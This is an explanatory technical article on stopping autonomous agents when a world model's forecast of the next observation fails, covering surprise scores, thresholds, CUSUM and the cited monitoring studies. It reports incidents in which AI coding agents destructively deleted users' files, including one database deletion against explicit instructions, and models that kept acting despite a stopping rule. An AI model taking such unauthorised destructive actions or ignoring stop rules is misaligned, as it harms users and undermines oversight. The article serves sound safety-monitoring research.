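# Stopping an autonomous agent when its forecast of the next observation fails

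## The rule and the loop it interrupts

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out with little or no human direction. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that runs commands on someone's computer. Some agents have a world model, which predicts the next observation (a sensor reading, a screenshot, a tool's reply) from the present one and the chosen action. The mismatch rule is a simple safeguard that compares this prediction with the observation that actually arrives and stops the agent when the two differ by too much. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) proposes the rule for robots, with an emergency stop once the prediction error passes a threshold, though its experiments measured the error and did not trigger the stop.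 Engineers have used the parts of the rule for decades, but the complete rule is still a proposal as a safeguard for agents that learn.

### One pass through the loop

The ordinary agent loop does not require the agent to predict what an action will do. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in agents that run on large language models, describes this loop formally. The agent has a goal g. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. Its policy, meaning its procedure for choosing actions, then picks the next action aₜ₊₁ based on the goal and the record of everything so far.

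The mismatch rule adds a forecast before each action and a comparison after it:

```
o = first observation
while the task is unfinished:
    a = action the agent chooses, given the goal and the record so far
    f = world model's forecast of the next observation, given o and a
    carry out a
    o_new = actual next observation
    s = surprise score of o_new, given f
    if s > threshold:
        halt, and hand over to the fallback
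    o = o_new
```

The agent has to make its forecast before the action runs, since a forecast written afterwards could be fitted to the result. Comparing the predicted observation with the true one also requires context. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), a judging model receives the task, the current observation, the action, the true next observation and the predicted one, and checks whether the prediction got the action's effect right.

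Some agents already compare expected and actual outcomes, but they usually respond to a mismatch with something milder than stopping. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a standard language-model agent as having a monitoring part that makes this comparison and replans when needed. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), an agent in a simulated science environment writes down the experimental result it expects, and a second model checks that prediction against the feedback. A mismatch can lead to a proposed edit of the agent's instructions, or to a guess at an unknown rule of the simulated world. Both designs leave the agent in control after a mismatch, whereas under the mismatch rule, code outside the agent decides to stop it.

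Some evidence supports putting the rule in the surrounding software, because an agent may identify a problem and still not stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examined small language models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, that searched for information with tools. The models identified useless results but kept searching. Giving them a stopping rule had little effect, though one model followed it some of the time, and a running count of useless results did not help. The paper's solution is to have the surrounding software enforce the stop. The evidence applies to the mismatch rule only by analogy, since useless search results are not failed forecasts, and larger models may behave better.

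### Twelve files and twelve thousand

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete 12 temporary files. The agent chooses a delete command, and the world model forecasts the reply "12 removed". The actual reply is "12,000 removed". The command's search pattern may have matched far more files than the agent intended, but the rule applies whatever the cause. The surprise score passes the threshold, so the agent is stopped before it can act again.

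The rule cannot save the 12,000 deleted files, because it compares the forecast with an observation that exists only after the command has run. The halt protects whatever the agent would have touched next. If the agent planned to empty the recycle bin and then copy the tidied folder over the backup, the bin and the backup survive, and a person can restore the files. If the command bypassed the bin and no backup existed, the halt protects only the rest of the disk.

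A case from July 2025 shows how the rule can prevent damage. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding assistant had permanently deleted his files. He had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The page says that the command to create the subfolder failed, but the assistant did not recognise this, and its move commands then overwrote all but one of the files. If the assistant had forecast that the subfolder would exist and checked this against a listing of the disk, the forecast would have failed while every file was still intact. Without the listing, there would have been nothing to compare the forecast with.

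In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relayed a developer's account that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The incident also wrecked the project's version history. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. If a single command deleted everything, the agent could not have compared its forecast with the result until all the files were gone. Halting after the first wrong folder could have saved the others if the agent had worked folder by folder. The rule can't prevent damage done within a single action, so its value depends heavily on how finely the agent's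 work is divided into steps.

### The terms, and where they come from

The forecast is the world model's prediction of the next observation. It can be a single value, such as "12 removed", or a probability for each possible reply. The forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the observation. Control engineers call this the residual. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a residual as a fault indicator based on a deviation between measurements and a model's computations.

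The rule uses a surprise score, a number that measures how unlikely the observation was or how far it was from the forecast. For a count of files, a workable score is the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the forecast count. A perfect forecast scores 0. If the forecast was 12 files, an actual count of 11 scores about 0.04 and a count of 12,000 scores 3. The agent stops when the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it stops whenever the count is off by more than a factor of ten.

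A halt means the agent can no longer choose its next action, whatever takes over afterwards. For an agent that manages files, this may mean pausing the process and messaging its owner. A drone in the air needs something to keep flying it.

A false alarm is a halt in a run that would have gone well. For example, if an update makes the deletion tool report kilobytes freed instead of files removed, the rule stops the agent when the tool replies "12,000", even though the deletion was correct. A missed fault is a fault that doesn't trigger a halt. If the agent deletes 12 files as forecast, but the wrong ones, the score is 0, so no choice of threshold will halt the agent.

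Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a fault and the alarm. Suppose the agent deletes files in batches of 12, and at some point a mistyped path starts adding two wrong files to every batch. Each batch now scores about 0.07, far below the threshold of 1, so a rule that checks each step separately never triggers the alarm. If the rule adds up the scores instead, the total passes 1 at the fifteenth bad batch, a delay of 14 steps. By then the agent has deleted 30 wrong files.

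Most of this vocabulary is older than the agents. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, designed filters whose error signals showed which sensor or actuator had failed, so that a control system could reorganize itself to compensate. Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, described the general method. A filter predicts the system's output on the assumption that nothing has changed, and the residual is the difference between the actual output and the prediction. A residual that does not stay small indicates a failure. The switch comes from runtime monitors. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that decides moment by moment whether a capable but untrusted controller may run the system or a safe one must. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical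 Systems* (2021) notes that this handover is abrupt, whereas some other designs correct the controller's output gradually. Shielding, a related method from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), checks an action before it is taken. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the learned policy may act only if a backup policy could still bring the system to safety from the state that follows.

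### Safeguards that resemble it

Many agents can already decline to act when they are unsure. That decision relies on the agent's confidence before the action, while the mismatch rule compares the agent's forecast with what it observes afterward. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents' stated confidence is accurate. Tasks on which an agent states 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time, and successes should carry higher confidence than failures. An agent that is 99% sure of its delete command would pass a confidence check and still lose the 12,000 files. The mismatch rule catches the error from the state of the disk, but only after the deletion, whereas an unsure agent that asked first would have lost nothing.

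A fixed prohibition says what the agent may never do, such as delete anything outside the temporary folder, and software can enforce it before the command runs. *Certified Control* (2021) describes runtime monitors of this type, which check and enforce a critical safety property. Enforcement is important because instructions alone may not stop the agent. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. But a prohibition covers only what its writers thought of, and it applies the same standard to every case. The mismatch rule compares each action's result with its forecast, so 12,000 deletions cause a halt if the forecast was 12 but not if it was 12,000. This makes the rule flexible, but it also allows a disaster to continue if the agent predicted it correctly.

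Agents can also fail to carry out the plans they declare. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) studies this failure. A monitor for it would compare the agent's actions with its declared plan, whereas the mismatch rule compares each observation with the agent's forecast. Such a monitor would not flag an agent that announces a deletion and then runs exactly that command, no matter what the command deletes. An agent that abandons its plan halfway would not trigger the mismatch rule as long as each observation matches its forecast.

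### Why designers want it, and what it assumes

The rule is attractive because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. Willsky describes an alternative to the residual method that runs several filters in parallel, one for normal operation and one for each kind of change the engineer can name. The residual method needs only the model of normal operation. Many learning agents already have such a model, because developers train one to generate practice data for the policy. Developers usually discard it afterwards, but Domberg and Schildbach keep it running, and they stress that their method needs no knowledge of the particular task.

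Stopping when a forecast fails matters most for changes that nobody foresaw. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) point out that a trained policy stops being reliable after such a change. The agent may flounder harmlessly, or it may endanger itself or others, and a halt gives an operator time to work out how to retrain it. In one of their test cases, a door no longer opens even with the right key, though the room looks exactly as it did in training. Nothing seems wrong until the agent tries the door and its forecast fails.

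The claim that the rule needs no examples of failure holds better for the forecast than for the threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that setting a threshold normally requires at least some idea of which novelties can occur, or examples of them to tune against. They therefore propose a detector that avoids a hand-set threshold.

The rule assumes that an agent's decisions cannot be trusted in unfamiliar situations. Domberg and Schildbach state this assumption explicitly. Their world model and policy learn at the same time from the same data, so where the world model predicts badly, the policy probably lacks experience too. This argument is reasonable for their design, but it is weaker when the predictor and the agent have different training histories, as when a developer attaches a separately trained predictor to a general-purpose language model. The predictor might then fail on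 a redesigned web page that the agent handles easily, or correctly predict a page that the agent handles badly.

Even with shared training, surprise is only loosely linked to danger. Domberg and Schildbach caution that a prediction error does not by itself mean that the situation is dangerous or that the agent is misbehaving, and they want the error interpreted further before it is used to judge safety. In their example of a car, an error in forward position is fairly easy to correct, while a sideways error is more dangerous. A score that counts the two equally would stop the car as readily for a forward error as for a sideways error of the same size.

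## How an agent forecasts its next observation and scores the error

To stop an agent when its forecast fails, a designer has to choose a model that predicts the next observation and a formula that turns the forecast error into a surprise score. The designer can write the model as equations or train it on recorded experience. Some trained models forecast the observation itself, such as the next camera image, while others forecast only a compressed description of it.

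### Equations of motion

For a machine with well-understood mechanics, equations of motion give the next state from the present state and the command. Sensors rarely measure the present state exactly, so the agent also needs a state estimator, which infers the state from noisy readings. The standard estimator for linear equations is the Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the state and the uncertainty of that prediction, converts both into a forecast of the sensor reading, and corrects its estimate when the actual reading arrives.

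The filter forecasts both the next sensor reading and the variance of the forecast's error. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the usual formula for this variance, S = CP⁻Cᵀ + R, where P⁻ is the uncertainty of the predicted state, C is the matrix that converts a state into a sensor reading, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. Suppose the filter forecasts that a robot's gripper will stop 20.0 cm from a shelf. If the predicted state contributes a variance of 0.03 cm² and the sensor 0.01 cm², S is 0.04 cm². Its square root, 0.2 cm, is the typical size of the error.

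Forecasting with equations requires no record of past runs, but the physics and noise figures must be accurate. If engineers leave out friction, the omission causes forecast error in every run. The noise figures usually assume that disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent from one step to the next. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) warns that the textbook threshold is unreliable when disturbances from the sea do not fit these assumptions, and recommends setting the threshold from recorded data or correcting the signal first.

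### Learned world models

A learned world model is trained on experience instead of being built from equations. In DreamerV3, the reinforcement learning method that Domberg and Schildbach used, an encoder compresses each observation into a short code. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the history and predicts the next code, and a decoder turns the predicted code into an observation. The training data needs to cover the situations the agent will meet, because the model's forecasts get worse quickly outside that data.

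Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, compared physics-based models with learned ones on the same 240 runs of a real robotic crane driven by human operators. In 160 of the runs, the experimenters knocked the load or weakened a motor. They measured average precision, which summarises detection quality across all thresholds; random scoring gives 0.17 and a perfect detector 1. With precise motion-capture measurements, a physics simulator tuned to the crane reached 0.77, and two plain learned models reached 0.84 and 0.86. With camera measurements alone, the simulator fell to 0.45 and the learned models to 0.41 and 0.53.

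The learned models had a modest advantage when the measurements were good, but measurement quality mattered far more than the choice of forecaster. The comparison also understates the role of physics, because the learned models were trained entirely on data from a simulated crane. The experimenters randomly varied the simulated motors and load so that the models would not depend on exact values.

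### Forecasts in a compressed representation

Much of a camera image is irrelevant to the task, so some models don't forecast pixels. They encode the frames seen so far, predict the encoding of the coming frames, and measure the distance between that prediction and the encoding of the frames that arrive. Such a model needs a lot of video but no decoder. However, a large distance between encodings may not correspond to an important change in the world.

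Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with V-JEPA2, a large video model, on simulated clips of a falling ball. The ball fell toward either a solid platform or a gap, and either stopped at platform height or kept falling. The model's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform, so a ball that passed through the solid platform, which is impossible, scored lower than one that landed on it. A single threshold, set on 24 separate scenes and applied to new ones, flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips, including every ball that landed normally.

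V-JEPA2 received no actions in that test, so models that take actions are closer to an agent's forecaster. Hristov and colleagues tried three of them. The error rose when they supplied the wrong action, as it should, but it also rose when they changed only an object's colour. For DINO-WM, one of the three, a wrong action raised the error by about 0.003, while a colour change of matched size in the image raised it by about 0.050. A robot that relied on this score might halt because someone had repainted a shelf. All these scenes were simulated, and the ball test covered a single family of them, so the results don't rule out compressed forecasts elsewhere. A designer still has to check what the score responds to before connecting it to a halt.

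### From an error to a surprise score

The simplest surprise score is the squared error, (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the forecast and y is the actual reading. If the agent forecasts that the gripper will stop at 20.0 cm and it stops at 20.6 cm, the score is 0.36.

Squared error works badly when part of the world is random. Suppose the same robot has a vibration sensor that responds to passing forklifts, and even the best forecast of its readings is typically off by 5 units. A routine miss of 6 units adds 36 to the total, a hundred times as much as the gripper's error. A threshold low enough to detect the gripper's error would stop the robot every time a forklift drove by.

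Dividing by the expected variance σ² corrects this. The scaled error, (y − ŷ)² / σ², is 9 for the gripper and 1.44 for the vibration sensor. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 0.3% of normal readings score above 9. For several readings at once, the formula becomes ỹᵀS⁻¹ỹ, where ỹ is the list of errors and S is the matrix from the Kalman filter, and it also allows for errors that tend to occur together. Its square root is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a set of data.

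Scaling the error improved average precision on the crane runs. Beddow and colleagues compared each run's signals with those from ten normal runs. With plain Euclidean distance, average precision was 0.83 on motion-capture data and 0.67 on camera data. Dividing each component by its normal spread raised these figures to 0.92 and 0.75. Also accounting for correlations between components left the motion-capture figure unchanged and raised the camera figure to 0.77. In a separate test, removing the spread that the world model forecasts at every step had a smaller effect, lowering the score from 0.90 to 0.88 on motion-capture data and from 0.59 to 0.55 on camera data.

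Many observations have no natural distance between them. A command may reply "12 removed" or "permission denied", and subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The negative log-likelihood, −ln p(y), needs only the probability that the forecast gave to the actual observation. If the forecast gave "12 removed" a probability of 0.95, that reply scores 0.05, while a reply with a probability of 0.0001 scores 9.2. For a continuous reading with a bell-curve forecast the score is

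```
−ln p(y) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²)
```

With σ at 0.2 cm, the gripper's reading of 20.6 cm scores 3.81, and a reading of exactly 20.0 cm would score −0.69. The first term of the score depends only on the width of the forecast and becomes important when forecasts are vague. The second term is half the squared error divided by σ².

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the belief before the observation, p, to the belief after it, q:

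```
KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln( q(z) / p(z) )
```

The sum runs over the possible states z. If a robot raises its probability that a door is locked from 10% to 90% after trying the handle, the surprise is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. An observation that leaves the belief unchanged scores 0, however improbable it was. A particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, so its negative log-likelihood is high, but observing it may not change the agent's belief about whether the coin is fair.

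A learned model can encode meaningless noise as though it were information, so noise can raise Bayesian surprise even though in theory it should not. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) injected noise into the sensors of simulated cars and robots that used DreamerV3, and Bayesian surprise rose with the intensity of the noise. This may be useful for stopping an agent, since a failing camera is a good reason to stop, but the score then does not distinguish a changed world from a faulty sensor.

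### Random error and reducible error

Some forecast error comes from randomness that no amount of training would remove, such as the forklifts' movements. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data would reduce it. The mismatch rule is meant to respond to epistemic uncertainty.

A model that forecasts a spread along with each value can discount randomness it has seen in training. To find the uncertainty that more data could reduce, developers often train several models on the same data and compare their forecasts. If all of them forecast a gripper position of 20 cm with a spread of 5 cm, the position itself is hard to predict. If one forecasts 20 cm and another 24 cm, each with a spread of 0.2 cm, the training data was not enough to determine the forecast, and at least one model is wrong.

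Neither method explains a single large error. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that an agent generally cannot tell from one such error whether the hidden state of the world changed or the observation was faulty. The agent should give the new reading more weight if the world changed and less if the sensor failed.

### Forecasts too vague to fail

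Scaling the error by the expected spread means that a large error can score low if the forecast spread is too wide. Suppose the forecaster still predicts that the gripper will stop at 20 cm but now gives a spread of 100 cm. The reading of 20.6 then has a scaled error of 0.000036. If the gripper travels the full 20 cm and hits the shelf, the scaled error is still only 0.04. If the spread is wide enough, no observation counts as a mismatch, so the monitor never halts the robot and appears to be working perfectly.

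Engineers can catch the crudest cases by averaging the scaled error over normal operation. When each observation is a single reading, the average should be close to 1. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), which describes a monitor for an eel-like soft robot, uses an upper and a lower limit. An average above the upper limit indicates a biased filter, and one below the lower limit indicates a filter that forecasts more spread than occurs. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) reports that the check is misleading when the filter has already discarded surprising readings, because the remaining readings make the average too low.

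A useless forecast can still pass this check. For example, a forecaster could ignore every command and always predict the gripper's long-run average position, 50 cm, with its long-run spread of 30 cm. Its scaled error would average exactly 1, but the error would look normal for any position within the gripper's usual range, including the wrong position for the current command.

A forecast should also be sharp, meaning that its predictive distribution is narrow. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) repeats the principle, due to Gneiting and colleagues, that forecasters should aim at "maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the forecasts imply.

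Proper scoring rules test both together. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes rules under which no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution of outcomes. Such a rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the forecasting software library scoringrules, notes that proper scoring rules discourage hedging.

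The scaled error is not a proper score, because a forecaster can lower it by claiming more uncertainty. Squared error measures the accuracy of the forecast's centre but not of its width. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the negative log-likelihood is strictly proper. In normal operation, the good gripper forecast, which has a spread of 0.2 cm, has an average negative log-likelihood of −0.19. The two poor forecasts score much higher, with averages of 4.82 for the one that ignores commands and 5.52 for the one with a spread of 100 cm.

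These averages test the forecaster before anyone relies on it and require only normal runs, but they do not fix an alarm that cannot detect failures. When the forecast has a spread of 100 cm, the negative log-likelihood is 5.52 for a normal stop and 5.54 for a collision with the shelf, so no practical threshold could separate them. A monitor can at least report when its forecast is too uncertain to detect faults. The detector in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* stops declaring new faults when its filter's uncertainty passes a set limit, and marks the data as temporarily uninformative.

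### Gravity, a gear and a broomstick

Domberg and Schildbach used a raw error, without scaling. At each step, their DreamerV3 agent forecasts the next 16 observations. To do this it also has to imagine its own next 16 actions, which it draws from its policy. Once the real observations have arrived, the score is the average absolute difference:

```
e(t) = (1/16) × Σ |x̂(t+i) − x(t+i)|,   for i = 1 to 16
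```

When a sudden change occurs, it affects only one of the 16 steps in this average at first, so the score builds up over the following steps. Domberg and Schildbach calculated the same kind of error for the reward, the number the agent receives as a measure of how well it is doing.

In the first test, a simulated two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps with a smoothed observation error of 2 or less. After gravity was raised by 50%, the figure dropped to its knees and kept trying to stand, and the error rose with every fall. The forecasts for the height of the torso and left leg became inaccurate, while the horizontal position of the right foot showed no notable change. The reward error also rose clearly.

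The second test used a simulated robot arm that picks up a ball and holds it at a target. At step 480, Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, so the same command turned the joint further. The largest discrepancy appeared in the elbow's speed of rotation. The smoothed error, which had settled at about 0.4 while the arm held the ball, rose to about 1.0.

This result supports a halt less than it appears to, because the error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was finding and lifting the ball as intended. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the faulty elbow would have stopped the arm during a normal pick-up. A score scaled by the error expected at each stage of the task might avoid this, but the experiment did not include one.

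In the third test, a 600-gram quadcopter flew between the corners of a square, first in simulation and then in a real room. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force pushed it above 0.5. In the room, an experimenter hit the drone with a broomstick at about step 205. The error had fluctuated more than in simulation, but the blow still produced a clear peak, and the error returned to its earlier level once the drone had rebalanced. The forecast of vertical speed was wrong throughout, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The reward error fell slightly at the blow, so it would have been a poor alarm on its own.

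Some changes in the experiments did not show up in the average error, although the errors in individual variables often changed noticeably. If an observation has 30 variables and the error in one jumps from 0.1 to 1.6, the average rises by only 0.05, which ordinary fluctuation can hide. Domberg and Schildbach found that local faults tend to produce concentrated errors like this, while global changes such as stronger gravity tend to produce small errors in many variables. They suggest monitoring variables individually or in small groups. But more monitors create more chances for a false alarm, and the experiments did not measure how often any threshold would stop a sound run.

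### A limit that the model computes

Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by having the world model calculate a new limit at every step. In the 2025 version of their paper they use DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. Let z be the model's code for the current situation, h its summary of the history, x the new image, and h₀ a blank history. The agent treats an observation as normal as long as

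```
KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)]  ≤  KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]
```

Each term in the inequality measures a distance from the full belief, which uses both the history and the image. The left side is the Bayesian surprise, the distance to the forecast made from the history alone. The right side is the distance to a blind guess minus the distance to the belief based on the image alone. In a familiar world, the history gives a good forecast and the image is easy to interpret, so the left side is small and the right side is large. With made-up numbers, the left side might be 0.5 and the right side 8 − 3 = 5. After an unforeseen change, the forecast fails and the image no longer fits what the model has learned, so the left side might rise to 6 and the right side fall to 8 − 5 = 3. The inequality then fails and the detector raises an alarm.

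The inequality is not mathematically guaranteed to hold in practice. Its derivation assumes a perfectly trained model, and the appendix describes the bound as a useful approximation. KL divergence does not obey the usual rules of distance, so the inequality can fail even when nothing in the world has changed.

Zollicoffer and colleagues ran their main small-scale test in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Besides the broken door, they put lava around the goal, removed the door, moved the agent to a random place, and reversed its movement commands. They compared the bound with two other detectors, RIQN and PP-Mare, which both need hand-tuned settings. RIQN trains five separate forecasting models on a million normal steps and feeds their errors into CUSUM, a running sum of excess error. PP-Mare decodes one image from the model's forecast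 and another from its state estimate after the observation, then compares them pixel by pixel.

| MiniGrid test | Novelty bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives in the unchanged world | 1% or less | 3% | 52% |
| Average delay, lava (steps) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.01 or less |
| Average delay, door removed (steps) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Average delay, agent moved (steps) | 0.01 or less | 0.08 | 6.29 |
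| Average delay, movements reversed (steps) | 0.01 or less | 0.11 | 2.34 |

RIQN's short delays in detecting the lava and the missing door are weak evidence that it detects changes well, because a detector that raises so many false alarms will sometimes be early by chance. The bound's low false positive rate is the stronger result. It held in all the Atari games and simulated robots that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested, where RIQN's false positive rate averaged about 30%.

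The bound worked less well on subtle physical changes. When the joints of a simulated four-legged robot became more heavily damped, the bound took 90 to 113 steps to detect the change, and its score distinguished changed conditions from normal ones barely better than guessing. It took 53 steps to detect that a boxer in an Atari game had lost the use of one arm, while PP-Mare took 23. Delays also depended on the world model. In the game Freeway, switching to a transformer-based model increased them from almost nothing to between 3 and 13 steps. The bound does not apply to diffusion models, which generate the next image directly.

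### The agent's own model or a separate one

An agent's own world model takes no extra work to build, but it shares the gaps in the policy's training. Zollicoffer and colleagues showed this in a grid world with a disabled goal. Their agent had always crossed the room from left to right, so its world model had never learned what the far side of the door looked like. When the agent turned round, the detector flagged this ordinary view as novel. The detector identified steps involving the disabled goal with an accuracy of 0.49, which rose to 0.91 after they trained the agent from both sides of the room.

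The same study compared the world model's surprise with the randomness of the policy's choices and found only a weak relation throughout training. This suggests that the policy's randomness would be a poor substitute for forecast error. It also casts some doubt on the assumption that a failed forecast marks a situation the policy can't handle, but doesn't refute it, because a policy can choose wrong actions with little randomness.

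A shared model can also miss errors that a separate one would catch. Suppose a robot sorts bottles and its encoder drops the text on the labels because labels made no difference in training. The policy then selects the wrong bottle, but the encoding of the new image still matches the forecast because neither contains the text. Domberg and Schildbach's method has some protection against this because it compares the decoded forecast with the raw observation. PP-Mare lacks this protection because both of the images it compares come from the model.

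A forecaster that is separate from the policy can learn from different data. Beddow and colleagues trained theirs on a simulated crane that moved its joints at random, in waves or not at all, so the data covered far more than the movements a skilled operator usually makes. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a world model to monitor a surgical robot whose policy imitates expert demonstrations, and sets the threshold from successful runs. A separate forecaster works for policies that have no world model, but if it is trained on broad data, it may stay accurate in situations the policy can't handle.

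A forecaster that adapts to recent events can also adapt to a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect. The crane model estimates hidden properties such as motor strength from the last few seconds of movement. If its forecasts used the current estimate, they would adjust to a weakened motor, and the error would shrink while the fault remained. Beddow and colleagues therefore fix the estimate at its normal value when they calculate the error. Using the current estimate instead lowered average precision from 0.90 to 0.81 on motion-capture data.

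The closest we have to a direct comparison is between the novelty bound, which uses the agent's own model to forecast, and RIQN, which uses five separate models. The novelty bound did better on false positives. But RIQN also used a different type of model and a different score, and it learned from the trained policy's runs, so it lacked the broader data that is the best reason to use a separate forecaster.

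## How forecast errors become a decision to stop

To decide when surprise scores should stop the agent, a designer has to set a threshold and choose whether to compare it with each score or with a running total over several steps. These choices determine how often the agent stops without cause and how long a fault can continue before triggering a stop.

### One step at a time

The simplest rule stops the agent as soon as a single score passes the threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, call this a stateless test because it keeps no record of earlier scores. It can stop the agent within one step, but its threshold must be higher than the errors that normal runs regularly produce. Small errors therefore never trigger it, even when they persist, like the two wrong files in every batch of the earlier deletion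 example.

Suppose a delivery robot forecasts its position after each move. When the robot works properly, the forecast is off by 0.3 cm on average, and a bump in the floor occasionally pushes the error to 1.8 cm, so the designer sets the threshold at 2 cm. Then a wheel starts to slip, and the errors over five moves are 0.2, 1.4, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.3 cm. None reaches 2 cm, so the robot keeps driving, even though four errors in a row above 1 cm would be very unusual for a working robot.

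### Adding up the evidence

A plain total of the errors would detect the slipping wheel, but it would also stop every sound run that lasted long enough. At 0.3 cm per move, the total reaches 3 cm after ten moves. CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by subtracting an allowance k from each error and never letting the sum fall below zero:

```
S(0) = 0
S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k)
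halt when S(t) ≥ h
```

With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold h of 3, the slipping wheel produces these sums:

| Move | Error e | e − 0.5 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The sum passes 3 at the fifth move, so the robot stops three moves after the slip began. A single harmless bump that causes an error of 1.8 cm raises the sum only to 1.3, so the robot keeps going. Each ordinary error of 0.3 cm then lowers the sum by 0.2, and it is back at zero after seven moves.

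The reset at zero keeps a long run of ordinary moves from delaying the alarm. Without the reset, 100 ordinary moves would lower the sum to −20, and it would then take almost 30 moves with the slipping wheel to raise it to 3.

The allowance has to be larger than the average error in normal operation, as Urbina and colleagues specify, or the sum will grow even when nothing is wrong. If the allowance is too large, the errors from small faults will never accumulate. A standard choice is halfway between the average normal error and the average error under the smallest fault worth detecting. For this robot, an allowance of 0.5 cm suits faults with an average error of about 0.7 cm.

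Urbina and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on a small water treatment plant, with each threshold set for a 1% probability of false alarm. In one trial, a pump kept running after the controller sent it a stop command, although its reported status was off. Only the cumulative test detected this. This is a single case, but accumulation is meant to find persistent deviations like this one.

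### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

A detector's performance depends on its detection delay and on γ, the average number of steps before an alarm when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold increases both.

Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, worked out the best possible exchange between them in 1971. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain that Lorden judged each detector by its worst case, meaning its expected delay when the fault starts at the least favourable time after the least favourable history. If the average time between false alarms must be at least γ, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

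```
delay ≈ ln γ / D,   where D = KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)
```

p₀ is the distribution of observations in normal operation, and p₁ is their distribution under the fault. D measures how much evidence of the fault an average observation provides. CUSUM achieves this delay if each step adds ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) to the sum. Each faulty observation adds D on average, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches about ln γ.

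If errors follow a bell curve and the fault shifts their average by m times their normal spread, D is m²/2. Each step then adds m(x − m/2), where x is the error measured in normal spreads. This is the error minus an allowance of half the shift, all multiplied by the constant m, so the simple recursion is optimal in this case.

The table below applies the formula with false alarms an average of 1,000 steps apart. The last column gives the average wait for a single-step threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

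| Shift caused by the fault | Evidence per observation, D | CUSUM, by the formula | Single-step threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal spread | 0.125 | 55 observations | 208 observations |
| 1 spread | 0.5 | 14 | 55 |
| 2 spreads | 2 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 spreads | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

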